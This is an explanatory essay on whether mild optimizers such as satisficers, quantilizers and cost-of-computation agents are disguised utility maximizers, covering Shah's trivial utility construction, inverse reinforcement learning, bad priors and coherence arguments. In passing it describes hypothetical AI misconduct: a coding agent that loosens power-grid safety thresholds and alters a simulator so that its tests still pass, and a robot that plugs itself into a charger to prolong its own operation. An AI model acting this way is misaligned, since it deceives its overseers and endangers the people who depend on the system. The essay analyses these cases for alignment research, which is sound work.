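# Why any behavior maximizes some utility function, and how to tell mild optimization from disguised maximization

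## The charge of disguised maximization and the designs it is aimed at

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that assigns a number to every outcome and picks the option with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. Economists and decision theorists use it as their standard model of a rational agent. Some AI safety researchers would rather build a milder agent, which does a job well enough and then stops, and have proposed several designs. A common objection, the charge of disguised maximization, is that the mild agent is still a maximizer. It too picks the top-ranked option, and its designers have only added some penalties or limits to the numbers used to rank the options.

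Suppose an agent planning a delivery route already has one worth 90 points. One minute of further thought would, on average, turn up a route worth 93, a second minute would bring that to 94, and any more would add nothing. Each minute of thought also subtracts 2 points, so the expected net scores are 90 for no further thought, 91 for one minute and 90 for two. If the agent thinks for one minute and then drives, it maximizes the route's value minus the penalty for thinking, though it looks restrained to an onlooker because it passed up a better route.

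Agents of this kind have a theory behind them, rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991. Its aim, in the wording of *Learning to select computations* (2017), is to choose computations so as to maximize the rewards of the resulting decisions minus the costs of the computations. The value of a computation is the improvement in the decision that the agent can expect from doing it and then continuing in the best way, less the cost of that whole course of thought. (The continuation matters. A minute of thought that yields nothing itself may be worth paying for if it makes the next minute fruitful.) When no computation has positive value, the agent stops and acts. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) puts the rule in one line: over computations c, maximize

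max_a E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

where the first term is the expected utility of the best action a, judged by the probabilities that computation c yields. So in this case no critic has to unmask anything. The agent's own designers define it as a maximizer, and the dispute is over whether that makes it any less mild.

The same stopping rule now appears in work on language models, such as *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), but actual models do not necessarily follow it closely. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that the points at stake only weakly affect how reasoning models allocate a shared budget of tokens, the fragments of text they reason in.

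The charge is older than these designs. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, held that people mostly satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, repeats an argument by Simon's opponents that the political scientist Jonathan Bendor named the "hallway syllogism": bounded rationality amounts to satisficing, satisficing is just search that takes into account how much computation it needs, and so Simon's program is "just a minor tweak" on the theory of optimal search. Bendor rejected the syllogism. Callebaut does too, and says that Simon studied how people decide, while the optimizers studied what they decide.

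Restraint is useful because the score an agent maximizes is nearly always somewhat wrong, and a wrong score does the most harm when a very capable agent maximizes it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. An agent acting at random does little damage because it could hardly get a code change accepted. A very capable agent finds that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a safe score would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants.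 One of those conditions is severe. It requires that knowing the worth of one outcome gives the agent no information about the worth of another, and their extension of the theorem relaxes this only for outcomes within the same cluster. A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging for anyone designing a mild agent. It shows that even a score containing very little information can beat the best policy chosen in ignorance, provided that something limits the optimization pressure by the right amount. The theorem proves that a suitable score and a suitable amount of pressure exist, but does not show how to find them.

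### Policies, histories and expected utility

The charge depends on a few terms that Levine (2026) defines for mathematicians in *Math for AI safety*. A robot told to paint a car pink can illustrate them.

A state is the condition of the world at one moment. For example, the car is white, the spray gun is half full, and the garage door is open. The robot receives only observations of the state, such as camera images, which are incomplete and may be noisy. A history is everything the robot has observed and done so far, in order. Two robots can be in the same state with different histories if one painted the car pink and the other found it already pink. Levine uses "trajectory" for a complete run from the first step to the last, including the parts of the world that the robot never saw.

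A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, for every history it might face, including histories that never occur. What the robot would do if the paint ran out is part of its policy even if the paint lasts. The policy doesn't include how the robot works out its actions, so a far-sighted planner and a very long lookup table could have exactly the same policy.

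A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. For Levine, an outcome can be a whole trajectory. The number could also depend only on the final state, so that a pink car counts the same however it came to be pink. Much of the argument over disguised maximization depends on which kind of utility function is allowed.

An agent usually chooses a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, rather than a specific outcome. Suppose the utility is 1 for a cleanly painted pink car, 0.6 for a pink car with a scratched door, and 0 for a car that is still white. The robot can use a spray gun or a brush.

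| Method | Clean pink car (1) | Scratched pink car (0.6) | White car (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray gun | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Brush | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |

The spray gun's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.82. An expected utility maximizer takes the spray gun, although it is the only option that risks leaving the car white. If the scratched car had a utility of 0.8, the totals would be 0.86 for the spray gun and 0.90 for the brush, and the same agent would take the brush. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding five to each, does not change any choice, so the absolute size of the numbers has no significance.

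A policy maximizes a utility function when no other policy has a higher expected utility under it. This is a relation between behavior and a function, so it can hold whether or not anything inside the agent computes the function. But Levine lists the required computation as a serious drawback of the classical picture. A real agent cannot compute exact expectations over an exponentially large set of trajectories, so real agents fall short of the definition whether or not they are mild optimizers.

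### Mild optimization and low impact

The best-known description of what a mild agent should do is *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its example, a user asks an advanced AI to paint one car pink, and the AI does so and then stops. It does not cover galaxies with pink cars or try to improve "the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score." The entry lists more than a dozen rival names for the idea, from "soft optimization" to "optimehzation," which suggests that it was far from having a settled definition.

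Taylor et al. (2016), in a survey of open problems in alignment, describe the same wish as having an AI system "not try so hard." Such a system would put in enough effort to make a good result likely, and its plans would be somewhat clever, but not the cleverest it could devise. Their examples show that a modest goal does not guarantee this. A system told to make only 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it has to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors were not faulty. They also note that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked capability, and that nobody could rely on this as systems improved. A problem they raise for the whole subject is that it is unclear how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard when it is unclear how to measure optimization.

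Mildness is easy to confuse with low impact, which concerns side effects. A low-impact agent is penalized for changing things it didn't need to change. One proposal compares the world if the agent acts with the world under a do-nothing policy, and penalizes the agent for the difference. Such an agent may still optimize very hard. After painting a car, for example, it could keep searching for strange ways to bring its penalty closer to zero. Taylor et al. describe a system that builds a house for someone and then keeps that person out, because a person living in a house affects the world and those effects count against the system.

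Conversely, an agent that is only mild might find, with little effort, a plan that fills the galaxies with pink cars. Yudkowsky therefore wants to combine mildness with low impact, so that the agent gets its impact fairly low and stops there. One reason, given on Arbital, is that an impact measure may contain a subtle flaw, and an agent is less likely to find it if it searches less hard for ways to lower its score.

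### Five designs

Suppose the painting robot has three plans for painting one car pink. An ordinary plan succeeds with probability 0.96. A careful plan, which adds a second coat and an inspection, succeeds with probability 0.999. An extreme plan, which adds a warehouse of spare paint and guards around the garage, succeeds with probability 0.9999.

A capped-utility maximizer maximizes the expectation of a utility function with a reachable ceiling, such as 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The ceiling limits the utility of outcomes, but the agent still ranks plans by their expected utility, so it takes the extreme plan. The two-valued function goes back to Simon, who suggested in 1955 that a decision maker might sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022, *Satisficing*).

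A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility passes a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, all three plans pass, and the definition doesn't specify which one the agent takes. It would even permit mixing a plan worth 0.98 with a small chance of one worth nothing, an example from Arbital's *Other-izing*. Simon's version also specified a search, in which the agent examines alternatives one at a time, stops at the first that meets its aspiration level, and may lower that level if the search goes badly. Writers use "satisficing" for both the threshold rule and the two-valued utility function, and some of the disagreement over whether satisficers are maximizers comes from switching between the two meanings.

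Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, invented the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over ordinary actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it (*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work). *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by expected utility. With 1,000 equally likely plans and q at 0.01, it would pick one of the best ten. Setting q to 1 makes the agent simply imitate the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward 0 it approaches a maximizer limited to actions in that distribution. Taylor also proved a bound on how much harm a quantilizer can cause compared with its base distribution.

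The route planner described at the beginning is a cost-of-computation agent. Its objective, which it maximizes, is the value of its decision minus a penalty for the thinking or searching that produced it. With this kind of objective, the painting robot would stop looking for better plans once the expected gain in success probability was worth less than the penalty for more searching.

A hard-budget agent takes the best option it finds within a fixed amount of search, and its designers set that limit outside the objective. If the robot has time to examine only the ordinary plan and the careful one, it takes the careful one, and it cannot go on to examine the third, however large the gain would be. Programmers of chess games do something like this when they limit how many moves ahead the computer looks, so that human players have a chance. Taylor et al. mention this practice alongside early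 stopping, in which engineers end a training run before the model fits its training data too closely.

Each of these designs fits some utility function, because one can be built for any policy by copying the policy into the utilities. The existence of a fitting function therefore proves nothing about mildness. Coherence arguments hold that an agent whose choices fit no expected utility function will do worse by its own standards, and anyone judging the designs needs to know how much these arguments add. Testing a design then requires a criterion. The criterion could limit what the utility function may depend on, or it could concern the outcomes the agent brings about, how it chooses, or how its behavior shifts when circumstances change.

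## How to write a utility function that any policy maximizes

The trivial representation takes one line to write. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a compact version in 2018. Take any policy π that picks one definite action after every history. For a history h and an action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent's score for a whole run is the sum of these numbers over all its steps.

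Suppose that every run lasts exactly T steps. No step can earn more than 1, so no policy can earn more than T. An agent that follows π earns 1 at every step, so it always earns T, and π is optimal. It is also the only optimal behavior, because if another policy has any chance of reaching a history where it departs from π, it earns at most T − 1 on some runs, and its expected score is below T. The proof works for any environment and any π, sensible or not.

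For example, suppose a robot in the garage ignores the car and twitches its arm at every step, and the utility function gives one point for each twitch. Over ten steps the robot scores 10, the maximum. It would score 9 if it pulled the spray trigger once instead of twitching, and 4 if it spent six steps painting the car pink and twitched for the other four. The color of the car has no effect on the score. The twitching robot's policy therefore meets the definition of an expected utility maximizer's policy.

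Nobody could use this fact to predict the robot, though, because filling in the ones and zeros requires already knowing what the robot does after every history. By contrast, someone who knows only that a delivery robot maximizes the number of parcels delivered by five o'clock can predict that it will take a detour when a bridge closes.

Shah credited the idea to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who had used it for a more hopeful purpose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, and they rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belonged to H. They added that a learned model might be too small to represent this function, might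 need too much data to learn it, or might generalize badly, and that the trained agent might still not behave as intended. These are difficulties in finding and using the function. Its existence is weak evidence about an agent because such a function exists for any behavior.

### When the agent can change how long it runs

The two versions differ in a detail that a coauthor of the paper pointed out in reply to Shah. The proof above assumed that every run has the same length. Suppose instead the twitching robot has enough charge for ten steps, and that plugging itself into a charger takes one step but lets it run for thirty steps in all. If it only twitches, it scores 10. If it plugs itself in first and then twitches, it scores 0 for the first step and 1 for each of the other 29, because π would also twitch after those histories. Plain twitching is therefore no longer optimal under U. The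 policy that maximizes U secures its power supply first, which is more worrying than only twitching.

The fix is to give no reward after the agent first departs from π. A robot that plugs itself in first then scores 0, one that twitches five times before plugging itself in scores 5, and one that only twitches still scores 10. This works in general because a rival policy behaves exactly like π, and gets the same reward, until it first departs. After that it gets no more reward, while π's score can only increase. The version by Leike and colleagues already does this if H contains only the histories that π can produce, since no continuation of a history with a wrong action is in H.

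The caveat matters whenever an agent's actions affect how many steps remain, for instance when it can break down, finish early or prolong its own operation. Shah's formula works unchanged if the number of steps is fixed, or if the run is endless and later steps are discounted at a constant rate.

The repair has a small cost of its own. After one departure every action earns 0, so the repaired function is indifferent to everything the agent does from then on, whereas Shah's function still favors a return to π. Subtracting 1 from Shah's numbers gets round both problems. Each matching action then earns 0 and each departure earns −1. Following π earns 0 from any history onward, which is the highest possible total, and a longer run offers nothing to gain. (Adding a constant to every step, unlike adding one to every outcome, can change a choice if the agent controls how many steps there are.)

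### Policies that randomize

Some policies, such as a quantilizer's, assign probabilities to actions instead of picking one. Suppose a robot twitches left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. It doesn't maximize the utility function that copies those probabilities, with 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. Its expected utility at each step is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a robot that always twitched left would get 0.7.

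No better choice of numbers exists. Let Q(h, a) be the expected total utility of taking action a after history h and then continuing in the best way. An agent that randomizes after h, taking each action with probability p(a), can expect at most

Σ p(a) Q(h, a),

which is a weighted average of the Q values. A weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it, and it reaches the largest value only if every action with a positive weight has that value. So a randomizing policy can be optimal only if all the actions it might take tie for first place. And once they tie, the weights make no difference. Any function that makes the 70–30 robot optimal also makes a 50–50 robot optimal, and a robot that always twitches left.

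A weaker form of the construction therefore still works. It assigns 1 to every action that the policy might take after a given history and 0 to every other action, with the same repair for runs of variable length. The policy is then optimal, but so is any other policy that takes only actions the original might take after the same history.

In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the quantilizer picks each of the best ten with probability 0.1. Any utility function over histories that makes this optimal must give all ten plans the same expected utility, so an agent that always picks the top plan is also optimal. That agent is the maximizer that the quantilizer was meant to replace, and no such utility function can rank the quantilizer above it. Yet the quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on spreading its choice across the ten plans. It makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as in the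 base distribution (0.1 against 0.001), while the maximizer makes the top plan 1,000 times as likely.

A history can record how often the robot twitched each way, so a utility function over histories can reward a 70–30 split, but the 70–30 robot doesn't maximize that function. Suppose the utility is 1 if exactly seven of ten twitches go left, and 0 otherwise. The 70–30 robot scores 1 only about 27% of the time. A robot that twitches left seven times and then right three times scores 1 every time, with no randomness.

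Another possible way to apply Shah's formula to a randomized policy is to include the random seed in the history. Most software generates random numbers deterministically from a starting number called a seed, so the policy is deterministic if the history includes it. But the formula then singles out one sequence of moves for each seed, and the probabilities come from the distribution of seeds, which is not part of the utility function.

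An objective can single out exact probabilities only if it depends on the probabilities themselves. One such objective adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities. For a single choice, let the score be expected utility plus the entropy, −Σ p ln p, and let the utility be ln 0.7 for left and ln 0.3 for right. The score is then 0 if the robot chooses left with probability exactly 0.7, and negative otherwise. (An action that the policy never takes would need a utility of minus infinity.) But this agent doesn't maximize expected utility, because the bonus depends on the agent's probabilities rather than on what happens in a history.

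### Free rewards, free planners and free beliefs

The entropy bonus also helps with the reverse task, inferring goals from behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behavior is not enough to identify the reward function, an observation they trace to Stuart Russell in 1998. They resolve the ambiguity for problems with an entropy term.

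Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell described the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy then earns 0 and none can do better. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* counts this among the "just silly" solutions, and explains that Ng and Russell responded by treating the choice of a reward function as an optimization problem. They looked for the function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

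The zero function shows even more plainly than Shah's function that "it maximizes something" is an empty claim, because every policy maximizes the zero function, while only one deterministic policy, π, maximizes Shah's. Requiring a policy to beat its rivals by a clear margin excludes the zero function. Under Shah's function, π beats each rival by one point for every departure from π, so excluding that function also requires some limit on what a utility function may depend on.

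Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the observed agent is any good at getting what it wants. They describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

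They single out several pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always returns π, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |

The middle pair is Shah's construction, written for states instead of histories. More generally, if a planner and a reward function fit some behavior, negating both gives another pair that fits it. For example, a robot that paints a car pink might be maximizing a reward for pink cars, or minimizing a reward that penalizes them.

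A mild agent's behavior is consistent with many pairs of planner and reward. A robot that paints one car and stops could have a maximizing planner and a reward that stops growing after the first car. It could also have a planner that settles for a good enough result and a reward that grows with every car. Its behavior alone therefore can't show that it is "really a maximizer".

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out a function that lists the right action for every history, even though the list looks very long. Armstrong and Mindermann show this, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits the policy is enough to generate the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair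 can be. For example, a chess program's policy may fill an astronomically large table, but a short program can still define the copied reward by running the chess program and giving a reward of 1 if the move matches.

Their result holds for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition. They also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the pair people would call reasonable is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to include facts such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway the price a person will pay for chocolate. Whether or not the conjecture is true, simplicity does not pick out the reasonable pair. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what the agent values or how it plans, and cannot get them from observing its behavior. An agent's designer is better placed because they can read its code.

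Even when the reward function is fixed in advance, a policy can be made optimal by choosing the agent's beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined. AIXI starts with a prior that gives some probability to every computable environment, updates on what it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. The reward comes from the environment, so a policy can't be copied into it. Leike and Hutter copied the policy into the prior instead.

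Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" can make an agent follow a chosen policy π. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent considers two hypotheses. In the first, the world is ordinary. In the second, the world looks the same as long as the agent follows π, but after the first departure the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The prior weights the hell hypothesis against the ordinary one in the ratio 1 to ε. If ε is 0.05, the agent assigns hell a probability of about 0.952 and the ordinary world about 0.048. Departing from π yields at most 1 in the ordinary world and 0 in hell, so its expected value is at most about 0.048. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. While it follows π, its observations are the same under both hypotheses, so their probabilities never change.

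Such a prior exists for any computable policy, and Leike and Hutter extend the result to any policy, computable or not, for an agent with a finite lifetime. Their "indifference prior", like the zero reward, makes every policy optimal for such an agent. It in effect scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the world, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does.

These are strange beliefs, and the paper on the indifference prior acknowledges this about that prior. It depends on a contrived programming language whose shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime, and the result no longer holds if the lifetime grows while the language stays the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and notes that Thompson sampling can ease the problem. A Thompson sampling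 agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if it were true, so it would sometimes leave the path and find out that hell isn't there. But it no longer simply maximizes expected reward under its prior.

A critic judging a design has to specify its beliefs as well as its goal. Otherwise, a robot that paints one car pink and stops can count as maximizing the number of pink cars, if we assume it is almost certain that painting a second would cause disaster.

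### Describing the options more finely

Philosophers of decision theory had already met this difficulty with people instead of policies. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) gives the example of Maurice, who would rather stay home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay home. No utility function over these three options can represent his preferences, because staying home would need a higher utility than itself.

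Maurice has an answer. Staying home after turning down a mountaineering trip makes him look like a coward, and staying home after turning down Rome does not, so these are two different outcomes. He therefore has four outcomes to rank, and his order is perfectly consistent:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit everything he does. The excuse is believable here, but you can remove any cycle the same way, by including the rejected option in the description of the chosen one. Shah's construction takes this to the extreme by including the entire history and the action in each description.

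The move also works on choices that involve risk. In the Allais paradox, a well-known problem for expected utility theory, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives these prizes:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
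| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. The last column is the same for L1 and L2, and the same for L3 and L4. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4. So an expected utility maximizer who prefers L2 to L1 must also prefer L4 to L3.

A common defense is that winning nothing in L1 feels worse because the person could have had $2,400 for certain. Let the utility of $2,500 be 1, of $2,400 be 0.96 and of $0 be 0. On tickets 1 to 34, L3 contributes 0.33 and L4 contributes 0.34 × 0.96 = 0.3264, so L3 has the higher expected utility. For L2 to have a higher expected utility than L1, the person must value "nothing, with regret" at less than −0.36. Then both choices maximize expected utility. This may well describe some people correctly, but a suitable number can be found whether or not the person feels regret.

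According to the encyclopedia, if every such repair is legitimate, expected utility theory is "effectively vacuous or impotent" as a standard of rationality. In its account, some philosophers accept this result and use the theory to organize a description of someone's beliefs and desires, rather than as a test a person could fail. Others look for limits on redescription. These limits might be empirical, such as a trade-off between a description's simplicity and its fit with the person's other preferences, or they might concern which differences a person may reasonably care about.

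Broome took the latter course, proposing that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Looking like a coward plausibly counts as such a difference, but having chosen on a Tuesday does not. (He also offers an alternative, which allows any description but requires indifference wherever there is no good reason for a preference.) Someone then has to judge which preferences are reasonable, and many decision theorists had hoped to require only consistency. James Dreier, in "Rational Preference" (1996), tried to avoid such judgments. He would ask Maurice whether he really cares how the option he takes relates to the one he turns down. If Maurice had never noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care, then his preferences are irrational after all.

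Both proposals were about people, but they carry over to machines fairly well. Broome's rule would exclude the twitching robot's utility function, since nothing about an arbitrary history makes a twitch more worth having than a wave. The robot cannot answer Dreier's question, so we have to look for the answer in its design. For a cost-of-computation agent, the answer is yes. The objective it uses to decide when to stop includes a penalty for each minute of thought, so a critic who mentions that penalty is describing the agent rather than inventing an excuse for it. For the twitching robot, nothing in the machinery corresponds to the ones and zeros in its utility function.

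### Why the construction helps neither side

The robot that paints one car and stops, the robot that only twitches, and a robot that fills the galaxies with pink cars each maximize some utility function. A critic who objects that the first robot maximizes something is right, but because all three do, this is no reason to distrust any of them.

A designer also can't show that an agent is safe by arguing, as designers usually do, that it doesn't really maximize anything. For a deterministic agent the claim is false, because there is a utility function that its behavior maximizes. For a quantilizer it is partly true, because no expected utility function singles out its exact probabilities. But this has little to do with safety. The same is true of a robot that tosses a coin to choose between two extreme plans, one that puts armed guards around the garage and one that surrounds it with a minefield.

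The charge becomes testable when the critic specifies a utility function and beliefs before seeing what the agent does. Suppose the critic claims that the painting robot maximizes the probability that at least one car is pink, and that it has accurate beliefs about its three plans. Then the robot should choose the extreme plan over the ordinary and careful ones. If it doesn't, the claim is false.

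## What coherence arguments show about goals, and what they leave open

A critic who names a utility function in advance needs a reason to expect a capable agent to maximize it, or at least to maximize something people would recognize as a goal. Many people have looked for that reason in coherence arguments.

The simplest of these arguments is what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, a second penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It is back where it started but three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat the round until the agent's money runs out. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, because it could have refused every trade and kept both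 the apple and the three cents.

The money pump works only if the agent regards the last apple as no better than the first. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up back at the start with less money, but this isn't a money pump, because the traveler wanted to spend time in Paris.

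In a 2023 discussion, Shah stated the money-pump argument as a small theorem. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to swap x for y, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose no trader can profit by leading the agent through a series of swaps back to where it started. Then if the agent would pay to swap x for y and to swap y for z, it must demand payment to swap z for x, because otherwise a trader could profit from the three swaps. An agent that nobody can pump therefore has no circular preferences. But the theorem assumes that the agent has a price for every swap and that its prices never change.

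### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem in this area goes further, from consistent preferences to a utility function. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries and has four axioms:

1. **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
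2. **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X, and Z otherwise, to a gamble with the same chance of Y, and Z otherwise.
4. **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

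The agent with the fruit breaks transitivity. People who make the usual choices in the Allais paradox break independence, because tickets that pay the same in both lotteries affect which lottery they choose. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that the agent would refuse any chance of it, however small.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose an agent satisfies the axioms and prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries. We can set the utility of an apple at 1 and the utility of a cherry at 0, and then offer the agent a choice between a banana for certain and a gamble that gives an apple with probability p and a cherry otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when p is 0.7, a banana has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict choices we have never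 observed. For example, an even chance of an apple or a banana is worth 0.85, so the agent will prefer it to a gamble with an 80% chance of an apple and a 20% chance of a cherry, which is worth 0.8.

Shah therefore describes the theorem as a compact way to write down an agent's choices. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries. If the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are enough to predict its choice between any two lotteries.

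The theorem doesn't restrict those ten numbers. An agent may like cherries best, or care only about the order in which it received its fruit. If the world is deterministic and the agent knows this, independence and continuity add no constraints, and the theorem requires only that the agent rank the outcomes without cycles. Shah finds it implausible that anyone could derive a danger to humanity from that requirement alone. How dangerous an AI is depends on which outcomes it ranks highly.

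### From coherence to goals

Even so, in some well-known arguments about AI risk, danger seemed to follow directly from coherence. Shah set out the reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). If people could spot a way to exploit a superintelligent agent, the agent could spot it too, and would fix it if that was worth the trouble. The agent would therefore look coherent to people, so they should model it as an expected utility maximizer. Since expected utility maximizers are dangerous, they should expect it to be dangerous.

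Shah objected that the arguments for danger concern goal-directed agents, whereas coherence arguments show only that some utility function fits the agent, which is true of any deterministic policy. Shah's examples include the twitching robot, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a long list of randomly chosen actions. Nobody can pump money out of these agents. They don't seem to have preferences in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear what exploiting them would mean.

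Shah argued that these agents need not be stupid, since an agent could contain a very accurate model of the world that has no effect on its actions. Anyone who insists that such an agent isn't intelligent has made goals part of the definition of intelligence. Shah agreed "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build such an agent, but this is a claim about what people build, so it needs evidence about people.

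Shah also noted that a standard argument for danger assumes that AI systems have goals. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* argued that AI systems would turn their goals into utility functions and protect those functions from change, but it defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to accomplish them. Another argument is that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. This is plausible if the function is wrong about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. But if the function assigns a value to each history separately, a designer who wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe causes only that minor harm.

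Shah conceded that an agent that explicitly represents a utility function and maximizes its expectation is probably goal-directed, because a function that fits inside an agent must be fairly simple. A capped-utility maximizer is such an agent. A satisficer and a quantilizer also calculate expected utilities, although they use them differently. So a designer can't defend any of these three mild designs by citing the example of the twitching robot.

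In a 2019 reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez accepted that every system maximizes some utility function, but proposed calling a system goal-directed only if an observer predicts it best by modeling it as an expected utility maximizer. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by asking which move would help it win than by working through its source code by hand. The twitching robot fails this test, because a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it perfectly. A program that models the whole world and then chooses the action with the highest score under the copied utility function is longer and predicts no better. The choice of programming language affects this comparison only up to a constant.

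Shah pointed out that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. On this test, a system may count as goal-directed only because the observer knows little about it. A defender of the test answered that it should also cover mice, which are harmless, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the optimizer in the best model of it becomes more powerful. Another commenter saw a practical difficulty: to find out whether the model fits a proposed AI, we would have to work out how the AI behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives people. (Formal measures of goal-directedness try to make this kind of comparison precise.)

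Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky assumed that the agent was goal-directed and used coherence arguments to show that it should be modeled as an expected utility maximizer. Shah answered that readers came away from Yudkowsky's talks and essays with the stronger claim, whatever Yudkowsky had intended. Kosoy conceded that even the weaker claim doesn't achieve much, because without further restrictions some utility function fits any behavior, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions. I think Kosoy's reading is the most useful for judging a design, though a critic still has to show that the agent has goals.

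### A pressure toward coherence

Fernandez and Kosoy both accepted Shah's logical point that coherence doesn't rule out any behavior. Grace replied that coherence can still be informative if it makes some behaviors more likely than others. Behavior that looks coherent from the outside may come from an agent that is not coherent inside.

Grace's example is Assistant-Bot, which buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7-a-week membership that adds morning classes, and later saves $1 a week by accepting a deal that restricts the member to evenings. The member now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An outsider could say the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the bot internally favors having a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting a dollar a week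 by its own standards and has a reason to change.

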